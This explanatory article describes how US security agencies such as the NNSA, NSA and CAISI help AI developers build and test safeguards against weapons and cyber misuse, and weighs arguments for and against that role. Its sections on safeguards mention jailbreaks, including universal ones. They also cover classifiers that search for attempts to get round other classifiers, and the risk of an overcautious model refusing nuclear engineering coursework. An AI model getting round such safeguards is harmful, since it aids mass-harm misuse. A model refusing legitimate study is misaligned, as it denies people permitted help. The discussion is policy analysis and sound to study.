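# Government security agencies and AI developers' safeguards against catastrophic misuse

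## What security agencies do for AI developers' safeguards

Companies that build advanced AI models try to stop people from using them to make weapons or break into computer systems. Since 2024 several of these companies, most of them American, have done part of that work with government agencies responsible for nuclear weapons, intelligence or cybersecurity. Both sides most want to prevent catastrophic misuse, which means using a model to help cause mass harm, chiefly with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. The companies control the models and see how people use them. The agencies know a lot about the harms, and some of what they know is classified, meaning the law restricts it to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. Their joint work ranges from listing warning signs to considering whether a company may release a model at all, and people who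 support the first often object to the second.

### From a threat to a safeguard

A misuse safeguard is any measure that keeps people from using an AI model to cause harm. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor use, and ban accounts. For these measures to work against catastrophic misuse, someone must first decide what they should look for. That work starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what route, and where a model would help them. The threat model affects how much a developer has to watch. An amateur working alone might gain from patient explanation of material that any university library holds, so a developer worried about amateurs has to watch a wide range of ordinary questions. A state weapons programme already knows that material and would gain only from help with a few hard steps, so a developer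 worried about state programmes can watch a narrow range, provided it knows which steps are hard.

The threat model depends on a judgement about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than with other available means, such as a search engine or a textbook. A model that recites an encyclopaedia article on uranium provides almost no uplift. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues describe the usual way to measure it: a study of how AI affects human performance relative to a status quo, typically a randomised trial in which chance decides who gets the model. The trial method is old and well understood, but they point out that researchers have hardly examined how well it works with frontier AI systems, the most capable models of their day. The US government is still working out its own guidance. In November 2026 the National Institute of Standards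 and Technology (NIST), the standards body of the Commerce Department, opened a draft for comment with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Nobody can run the full trial for nuclear weapons, so estimates of uplift there depend on the judgement of people who know weapon design.

A threat model is too general for software to act on, so someone has to turn it into risk indicators, which are topics or technical details that suggest a dangerous purpose when they appear in a conversation. Choosing them is hard because power reactors and bombs rely on the same physics, and students, nurses, engineers and journalists all ask about radioactive material. A useful indicator comes up often in dangerous conversations and rarely in legitimate ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear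 chats* (2025) described how a legitimate researcher and a would-be bomb maker can look much alike to an AI provider. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) drew up a list of nuclear indicators for this purpose, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a classifier from it.

A classifier is a separate AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign, as a spam filter labels email. Developers can also train the model itself to refuse, which needs no second system but fails whenever a deceptive prompt works on the model. A classifier can still catch misuse when a refusal fails, and the developer can update it without retraining the model. In one account of its safeguards, Anthropic lists classifiers that block concerning uses in real time and more powerful ones that search afterwards for attempts to get round the first set. Anthropic also gives some users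 a model whose output the classifiers do not restrict, so someone has to decide who qualifies.

The next step is enforcement, which can mean blocking an answer, reviewing an account or closing it. This is difficult because real misuse is rare. Suppose that ten conversations in a million come from people who want a weapon, and that a classifier catches all ten while wrongly flagging one benign conversation in a thousand. It will flag about 1,010 conversations, of which about 1,000 are benign. If a company banned every flagged user, it would ban about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one, so someone has to review the flags before the company acts on them. Anthropic also reviews several flagged conversations together, because the added context can show that they are harmless.

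Early mistakes carry over into later steps. If the threat model leaves out a route to a weapon, nobody writes indicators for it, so the classifier does not flag conversations about it and reviewers never see them. Testing on the developer's own examples will not reveal the gap, because those examples come from the same threat model. This is the main practical reason for a developer to want help from weapons experts.

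Outsiders can also help by red-teaming the safeguards, which means deliberately attacking them to find out how they fail. With AI models, much of this work is a search for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A jailbreak that yields one vague answer matters little. Anthropic worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which draw out detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. Testers also want to know what a model could do without safeguards, because that determines how much the safeguards have to prevent. For this purpose, developers frequently give government testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

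All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without the classifiers and account bans. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4, therefore pairs measures against catastrophic use with measures against theft of the weights. Some developers publish their weights, after which a list of indicators from a weapons agency is of little use to them.

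### The agencies and what they know

The NNSA, part of the Department of Energy, maintains the American nuclear stockpile and works against the spread of nuclear weapons, so its staff know what a weapon designer has to find out and which parts of that are not in any textbook. It can draw on the department's national laboratories. Its staff can also test models themselves, and they spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment before they and Anthropic began work on countermeasures.

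The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. It describes itself as a member of the intelligence community and a combat support agency of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Its mission statement covers both cybersecurity and "computer network operations", which include breaking into other people's networks. Both kinds of work require much the same skill, since a person who can find a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it. That makes the agency an obvious judge of whether an AI model is good at hacking. The Axios journalist VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to red-team the top models. The NSA also runs a Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly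 the AI Security Center, which promotes the secure use of AI in national-security systems and among defence contractors.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit inside NIST, handles civilian testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the unit's new name, gives its mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate also includes guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. CAISI evaluates foreign models too, including GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISI's budget in November 2026 at $10 million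 a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, knows the likely victims of a cyberattack. It issues binding directives on defending civilian federal networks and works with operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. On AI models, it is mostly concerned that defenders get good tools before attackers do.

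The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models and their safeguards for the British government. It is CAISI's closest foreign equivalent, and the two have run a joint exercise.

### Four roles

An agency can act as a developer's threat adviser, tester, gatekeeper or customer. An adviser tells the developer what to look for and leaves the decision to the developer, as the NNSA did with its indicators. A tester finds out what a model can do, or whether its safeguards work, and reports the result. CAISI does this under agreements with companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

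An agency acts as a gatekeeper when it decides whether, when or to whom a company may release a model. On paper, no American agency has this role over AI models in general. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), disclaims any mandatory licence, although it has the NSA director decide which models exceed a secret threshold of cyber capability and so count as "covered frontier models". In practice, the administration has gone further at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses this case alongside the order's voluntary approach.

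Finally, an agency may want the model for its own work. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing national-security officials to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that advises a developer wants the model to refuse dangerous requests, but as a customer it may have lawful reasons to make some of them.

Much of the dispute over these arrangements is about agencies moving from one role to another, such as from testing models to controlling their release, which happens when a company cannot ignore a test's result. Under the June order, a company may decline to hand over its model but cannot refuse the label. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides on a benchmark "you can't see or contest". VandeHei goes further and writes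 that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names neither the models nor his sources, so the claim is hard to assess, but if it is right, the United States already has a gatekeeper whose role no law describes. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the government has not published the testing framework it finished in August 2026.

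Advice can become something like an order in the same way. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (AFP, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies had to guess how far the request was an order. Testing can also affect what the government buys. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support evaluation of AI when agencies buy it, and a poor result could cost a company sales. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The statement concerned a testing programme, but the NSA also runs its own operations.

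Such shifts affect what a developer is willing to share. A company has more reason to show its weakest points to an adviser than to someone who may delay its release. The Congressional Research Service notes that firms that join the review under the June order may face more probing questions about how they built their models and the results of their own red-teaming.

### Timeline

- April 2024: the NNSA begins testing Claude for nuclear risks.
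- May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.
- August 2025: Anthropic announces its nuclear classifier.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 2026: the administration makes Anthropic suspend access to a model.
- August 2026: the White House finishes its testing framework.
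- 29 September 2026: AI companies sign a White House accord on safety controls and audits, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
- October 2026: Trump puts Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of an AI task force.
- 24 November 2026: NIST opens its draft on uplift for comment.
- 2 December 2026: the NSA urges an immediate move to new encryption.
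- 5 December 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI disclose weaknesses in existing cryptography, in a joint statement from Anthropic (2026).

### Three positions

Supporters, including Anthropic, argue that a private company cannot judge the gravest risks alone because the agencies hold the secret knowledge it would need. Opponents argue that letting an intelligence agency use a secret standard, as the June order does, gives it a power over lawful products that nobody outside can check. Tech Policy Press singled out that feature of the order for criticism. Others would let the agencies take part only under public rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) states the underlying principle for AI generally, that verifiable evidence should replace faith in institutions.

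## The case for working with security agencies

Supporters of these arrangements tend to make one or two points each, in a company announcement, a press release or a comment on a presidential order. Put together, their points make this argument:

1. The facts that define a nuclear risk are secret, so a developer cannot judge that risk alone.
2. A safeguard built from real threats blocks less harmless work than one built from guesses.
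3. Security agencies see what hostile states and groups are attempting.
4. The agencies have the cleared staff and classified facilities that tests for the gravest harms require.
5. Only a state can act on much of what the tests find.
6. Therefore developers should work with security agencies when they design and test safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

Each reason for working with security agencies adds to the case without depending on the others. Someone who doubts that the government knows more than companies do about hacking, for example, can still accept that only the government can test a model on bomb design.

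### The argument from secret knowledge

When Anthropic announced its nuclear classifier, it said it went to the NNSA because nuclear information is secret. If a model gives a detailed answer to a question about weapon design, an employee with a physics degree can check the answer against textbooks, but has nothing to compare it with if it goes beyond them. The answer might be a confidently stated mistake or a real design secret, and only a real secret would be a reason to hold the model back. An NNSA scientist can tell which it is. The employee also does not know which questions to ask.

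Developers cannot solve this problem by hiring experts, because under the US Atomic Energy Act a retired weapon designer would break the law by telling uncleared colleagues which details matter. When Anthropic's tests with the NNSA became public, Firstpost paraphrased Marina Favaro, the company's national security policy lead, as saying that American companies lead the development of AI but federal agencies have the expertise to evaluate national-security risks. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Wendin Smith, an associate administrator at the NNSA, called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for the work. Both women were speaking for parties to the arrangement, but the Atomic Energy Act's restrictions support their claim in the nuclear case.

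Not knowing which topics matter to a weapon maker can also lead developers to restrict harmless work. Anthropic warned that an overly cautious AI system might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework. Suppose a developer has thought of twenty technical topics that might interest a bomb maker, and students ask about each of them equally often. Without more information, the developer has to watch all twenty. If a weapons scientist tells it that only three matter, it can stop watching the other seventeen and flag 85% fewer student conversations. This doesn't reduce security, because questions about those seventeen topics were never a sign of weapons work.

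But the same scientist might name a topic the developer had missed, which would add flags. So expert knowledge makes a safeguard more accurate, but it makes the safeguard less restrictive only where the developer's guess about what to flag had been too broad. Anthropic's classifier flagged no benign conversations in a preliminary test, which is encouraging, but the company did not compare it with a classifier it had built alone.

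### What the agencies can see

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the June 2026 order. In a post that IBM quoted, he wrote that the government has "unique visibility into security threats" and risks to critical infrastructure, as well as classified systems that companies lack. He said companies understand the models and know how to test and safeguard them, and concluded that the two should combine their strengths.

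Security agencies could tell a developer which steps a state's weapons programme is stuck on. The recent alarm over encryption shows what intelligence can add. According to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Anyone who stores a message today can read it once a method of breaking the encryption arrives, so a weakness can matter years before anyone can exploit it. A developer that looked only at its own users could not know that anyone was storing the data.

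Intelligence agencies follow states and organised groups better than they follow individuals. A person who has never contacted a known group may first reveal a dangerous plan in a conversation with a chatbot, which the developer can see but the agency cannot. So the developer probably has a better view of amateurs working alone. Lehane allows for this, since he wants each side to contribute what it has, but his argument also depends on the agencies passing on what they see.

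### The argument from government capacity

When a tester checks whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, both the questions and a correct answer may be classified. The tester therefore needs a clearance, and the model has to run on a computer that the government has approved for such material. In 2024 President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. A month later, Axios described Claude as the first frontier model in a top secret environment. The facilities have since grown. The Department of Energy reports in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* that the laboratory now runs such models on Venado, a classified supercomputer, for its own national-security work.

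CAISI's agreements with developers also provide for classified testing. Officials from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Chris Fall, the centre's director when it announced the May 2026 agreements, defended them in a statement published by NIST, calling "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. Independence is a further reason for outside testing, beyond Anthropic's reason for going to the NNSA. A company has an interest in the result when it tests its own model, so an outside tester would be worth having even if the company knew everything the government knows.

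The government's capacity is uneven, however. Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the director before him had lasted only days. According to Associated Press, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The NSA is far larger, and VandeHei counts tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. For cyber capabilities, then, an argument based on staff and facilities favours the NSA over the civilian centre, unless Congress pays to build up the centre. Companies can also acquire some of this capacity themselves, although the state still decides who gets a security clearance. Defence contractors employ cleared staff, and Firstpost reported that Anthropic relied on its partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's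 cloud-computing business, to prepare Claude for the NNSA's tests.

Governments can also do more than developers when they find a user seeking a weapon. A developer can close the account, but the user can open another with a competitor. A government can investigate, make an arrest or warn an ally.

The encryption weaknesses raised the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic and OpenAI found them separately while testing unreleased models, reported them to the government, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Both companies have brought forward their own move to safer encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, but they could not upgrade everyone else's systems. The NSA's public call for faster upgrades reached far more organisations, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies backed it. Trump's June order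 also directs the Treasury secretary to set up a permanent clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA to coordinate finding, confirming and fixing ordinary software flaws.

On 5 December, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, said that cooperation between the companies and the government was "essential" to the country's commercial leadership and its security. He did not explain why in the statement. Caputo and colleagues quoted an unnamed official who came closer to giving a reason, saying that terrible outcomes become even less likely while the two sides work together.

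A company with enough users can sometimes force a change faster than a regulator could. Google said on 3 December that from mid-March it would stop recognising website certificates that use P-256, a common encryption standard, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*. That gives website owners a pressing reason to switch, though no government ordered them to. Google acted a day after the NSA's warning, so the state may have prompted the decision.

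VandeHei gives the most favourable judgement of how this has worked in practice. He reports that the companies had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about their unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The progress stayed secret for months, and the NSA then issued its warning sooner than the companies expected. Although he claims that the agency vets unreleased models more heavily than the public knows, he concludes that this "seems like smart, proactive thinking". The government learned of a danger before anyone had broken the encryption, which is what supporters of cooperation hope for. But this is one episode, and the upgrades have barely begun. VandeHei does not defend the secrecy, which he says he cannot fully explain.

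### Beyond nuclear weapons

The case is strongest for nuclear weapons, because the essential knowledge is secret and concentrated in one department. Much of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons, by contrast, is in published research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, shows how much a company can do with published knowledge. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and also used outside testers. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty but chose its safeguards based on this judgement. It says this would have been hard to do alone for nuclear weapons.

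In cybersecurity, some knowledge now flows from the companies to the agencies, since the companies found the encryption weaknesses themselves. The NSA may already have known of some and kept them secret, but VandeHei writes that the companies' progress alarmed it.

A better account of the threat would also do less to spare harmless work in cybersecurity. Defenders and attackers make the same requests, such as asking a model to find the flaws in a program. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors and the company was still improving its classifiers. It expects the classifiers to keep blocking some benign uses. It also lets vetted people and organisations use Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions. Defenders differ from attackers in who they are, not in what they ask, so an agency's experience of vetting people might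 help more than a list of dangerous topics, which would help little.

The agencies' insight into hostile states and the government's power to respond matter at least as much in cybersecurity as in the nuclear case. Supporters of NSA involvement should therefore base their argument more on these than on secret knowledge.

### What supporters do not claim

The case for working with security agencies does not require giving them a veto. Anthropic presented its classifier as a product of voluntary cooperation, and Fall's agreements were voluntary too. The order that Lehane praised only encourages developers to give the government early access, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.

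Giving security agencies a veto over releases would require the further premise that whoever knows most about a danger should also decide what to do about it. But the decision to release a model also depends on what the model would do for its users and whether rival models already offer the same help, and a weapons scientist has no special knowledge of either.

Some supporters are nevertheless moving in that direction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast posted on 6 December that the government would set the plan and the rules for the companies' work on cryptography. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the government had "correctly" decided that it should make such choices, including who sees what and when. Altman was speaking only of cryptography, where a discovery can endanger people who have never used OpenAI's products, but he accepted the government as a gatekeeper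 in that field. Lehane's argument for pooling strengths does not require this.

The argument also doesn't show that cooperation will last. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump told federal agencies to stop working with its technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) points out that the nuclear agency was among Anthropic's partners. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a judge in California sided with Anthropic in August over the wider restrictions, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. A developer can therefore lose an agency's help over a dispute unrelated to weapons safeguards. It could keep using any indicators it already had, but nobody would update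 them.

### Could open research supply the same knowledge?

One objection to the whole argument is that universities and independent laboratories could study the same risks and publish their findings, so anyone could check the work and no developer would need a secret partner. The NNSA's list of nuclear indicators seems to support this objection. The agency wrote it at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff, so the items cannot be its most closely guarded secrets.

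The best reply is that the list's value lies in the selection. If someone who has seen an exam paper tells a student which five chapters of a textbook to revise, the student learns a great deal, even though anyone can buy the textbook. Similarly, a researcher using only public information might write down every item on the NNSA's list along with a hundred others, and have no way of knowing which to cross out. The agency can use secret knowledge to make that choice and share the result without the reasons. If researchers worked out the reasons for themselves, publishing them could help a bomb maker. Other developers could still benefit without publication, because Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that they could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

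A drawback of this reply is that if the selection itself reveals information, the agency has good reason not to publish it, and outsiders then cannot judge whether the list is any good.

The reply is also much weaker for cryptography, where open research has long supplied most of what defenders use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two improved attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, and other cryptographers could examine the reasoning without a security clearance. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses that do affect encryption in use, and they are withholding their methods.

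## The case against

Critics object to these arrangements for different reasons. A nuclear-safety specialist doubts that the models contain any information worth guarding, while a cybersecurity expert thinks other countries will develop the same abilities whatever the American government does. Think tanks on the left and the right object to the power the June 2026 order gives the president, though several of them accept that the government may sometimes need to review a model. Unlike supporters' reasons, these objections often cannot be combined, so it matters which one a critic holds.

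### The threat is assumed

Heidy Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article, Gault (2025) writes that Khlaaf considers Anthropic's nuclear safeguards both "a magic trick and security theater", in a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

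The same reasoning makes the government's tests hard to interpret. Suppose NNSA staff ask a model for a design secret and get nothing useful. The safeguards may have worked, or the model may be unable to answer even without them. Testers can check by trying a version without safeguards. But if that version fails too, they still don't know whether the safeguards would hold on a model that could answer.

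Khlaaf's objection assumes that a model can reveal only what it has read. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes physics common to reactors and weapons. That physics is public, and a capable model might use it to work out an answer the government classifies. Since October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have found encryption weaknesses while testing unreleased models, which suggests that training data does not set a firm limit on what a model can help people work out. The comparison with weapons is imperfect, because a computer can check mathematics, whereas weapon designers learned much of what they know from physical tests.

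Secrets can also reach a model through its users. Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* mentions that the public version of Claude might reject documents with classified markings, a precaution that would be pointless if secrets could reach a model only through its training data.

Khlaaf's point and the supporters' argument from secret knowledge are strongest for the same weapons. The better a government keeps a secret, the more help a company needs to recognise it, but the less likely a model is to have learned it. Both arguments are weaker for biological weapons.

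Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a broader complaint in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that AI companies now both measure the risks of AI and decide how much risk is acceptable. They compare AI with nuclear power, drawing on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors. Starr proposed an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk that people already accept. He also held that in a democracy experts should only measure a risk, and society's decision-makers should choose how much of it to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use a supposed arms race with China to justify looser limits.

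Critics also find the companies' limits too vague to test. Engineers grade safety equipment by how often it may fail when needed. Equipment at the second of four "safety integrity levels", for example, may fail between 0.1% and 1% of the time. AI companies' frameworks instead refer to models not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without a number or a definition. A regulator that treated a classifier like a reactor's shutdown system would limit the share of dangerous requests the classifier could miss and require the company to prove that it met the limit.

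Supporters could reply that bringing in an agency helps because an agency, unlike a company, answers to an elected president. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably disagree. They cite Starr's observation that military organisations, like autocracies, judge risks more by what preserves the regime than by what happens to individuals.

Their paper is mainly about military uses of AI, and they call many claims about dangerous capabilities speculative. That view was easier to defend in April 2025 than it is now. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Their question about who should set the limit matters whether or not these claims are speculative, and it is more pressing if the danger is real.

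### Secrecy removes accountability

Merve Hickok heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on rights and democratic values. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), she objects to the NSA judging models against a classified benchmark, though she does not dispute the need for better cyber defence. The June order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Hickok sees no way to obtain the criteria or the results through a freedom of information request. She contrasts this with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish criteria, take public comment or keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

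She quotes Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy concerned with AI. He expects "a classified review and private collaboration" to settle the most serious questions about AI's military, cyber and social power.

Later reporting and commentary identified other things outsiders do not know. According to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, the order provides no way to challenge a designation, and the public cannot tell whether the test covers threats beyond those intelligence agencies care about most. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that it was still unclear which models the finished framework covered, and even who had access to the document. Hickok reports that the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

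Secrecy can also hurt people who don't build AI. Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that depends on encryption. After Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses but withheld the details, he complained of having to make decisions based on "whisper networks", according to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026). He has to trust that the companies are not hiding attacks from him.

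This objection assumes that the government could disclose more without helping attackers. Hickok acknowledges the main reply, that an adversary who knew the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. But this is a much stronger reason to hide the test questions than to hide the threshold or deny companies an appeal.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle, and cites encryption as a precedent for publishing a threshold while keeping the methods of assessment secret. For decades, the government's export rules have publicly stated how long an encryption key has to be before they apply. But anyone can measure the length of a key, while measuring a model's skill at hacking requires tests, so a public threshold for AI would be harder to write and easier to dispute.

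The objection to secrecy applies most strongly to an agency that makes decisions, such as the NSA. The NNSA's nuclear indicators are also secret, but Anthropic can stop using them if they work badly. No developer can overrule the NSA's judgement that a model is covered.

### Access becomes leverage

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, at first called the June order "a step in the right direction", though imperfect, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. He was already worried about how much discretion officials had over which models count as covered and which "trusted partners" get early access. He thought an administration might use that discretion against companies it was in conflict with.

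Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline. By July, Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) described "a licensing system in disguise" that was in some ways worse than open licensing. Londoño also dislikes the approach of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, but says that agency must at least give technical grounds tied to specific risks and is overseen by Congress. Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to get its models back online, and the public learned of the alleged flaw in the models' safeguards from the press.

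Others on the right reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries most about speech. If a company cannot earn anything from a model until officials approve it, officials can demand concessions, which might come to include a say in what the model tells people.

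The objection is just as common on the left. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. In the other, it holds back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps a company in which the president's family has invested. Because the government does not publish its rules or its reasons, voters might never find out. The Center accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress and the courts to be able to check such decisions.

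Christopher Koopman makes a narrower complaint, that a developer cannot refuse the label "covered frontier model". Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* adds that the government may not even tell a developer how the NSA assessed its model. The order attaches no penalty to the label, so Koopman's point matters only if a labelled company faces some consequence for refusing to cooperate. The action against Anthropic gave other developers reason to fear such consequences.

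All these critics assume that some administration will use its discretion for purposes other than safety. Tom's Hardware supports Londoño's warning by citing the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. That decision makes the assumption more plausible, because it is good evidence that officials will punish a company they are in dispute with. It is weaker evidence that safety testing gives them the means to do so, since the Pentagon relied on its power over its own contractors and did not need early access to a model.

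NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, defended the order by saying that it covered only models that represent a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". He also argued that shortening the review from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 let companies take part without delaying a release. But the threshold is secret, so outsiders cannot confirm that the order is as narrow as he says.

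According to an article in Just Security, courts would quickly block any compulsory licensing scheme without a basis in statute. But this protection is limited. The administration used its existing powers over exports to take a model off the market without a licensing law, though Londoño calls that use of them questionable.

The most persuasive reply, an article in Lawfare, accepts that a secret benchmark and a say over partners give officials "a lever to pick winners and losers", and that a voluntary programme can become the template for a mandatory one. It still judges these drawbacks "worth bearing" because the cyber threat is so serious. Whether that is right depends on how much safer the review makes people, which is hard to estimate because of the secrecy.

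### The state gains reach and the companies gain legitimacy

An agency that receives a model for testing may want to use it for other purposes. Hickok points out that developers train these models on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people, and that the order does not mention privacy or civil liberties. She is also concerned about what the models make possible. A model that can infer a person's habits or politics from scattered data would be useful to an agency that collects such data.

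The same access could help the government's hackers. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues), a collection of reactions published by the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, includes a comment by Jen Roberts headed "The US will gain an offensive cyber advantage". A programme meant to prevent hacking could therefore also assist it, though some readers would count that in the order's favour.

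This objection assumes that safety testing gives agencies something they could not get otherwise, but they can already get much of it as customers. In July 2025, Hindustan Times reported that every American intelligence agency was widely using the leading companies' models, and that the Pentagon had just awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic had also adapted a version, Claude Gov, so that it would not refuse to work with classified documents. Testing gives an agency access a few weeks before the public, and sometimes to a version with fewer safeguards. The early access could be valuable for hacking, because software makers may not yet have repaired the flaws that the model finds, but it matters much less for surveillance, which goes on for years.

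Defenders can also point to limits on what the agencies may do. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the memorandum Trump signed days after the order bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but that will not satisfy critics of surveillance the law already allows. The nuclear project is a better answer, at least for users' conversations. Anthropic protected its users' data and tested the classifier with synthetic prompts, so cooperation on a safeguard need not expose what real people type.

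AI companies also gain from these arrangements. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers borrow terms from safety engineering without meeting its standards. One is "safety case", which traditionally means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Using such terms loosely, they argue, can give a system "a veneer of safety". An agency's name could have the same effect. If a company announces that nuclear weapons experts helped build its classifier, the public has more reason to trust it, but most people cannot check whether the trust is deserved.

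In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, the center's scholar Stout praises much of the order but warns that the review could favour established firms. Biometric Update raises a related worry that early access could create "a privileged circle" of organisations around the most important technology.

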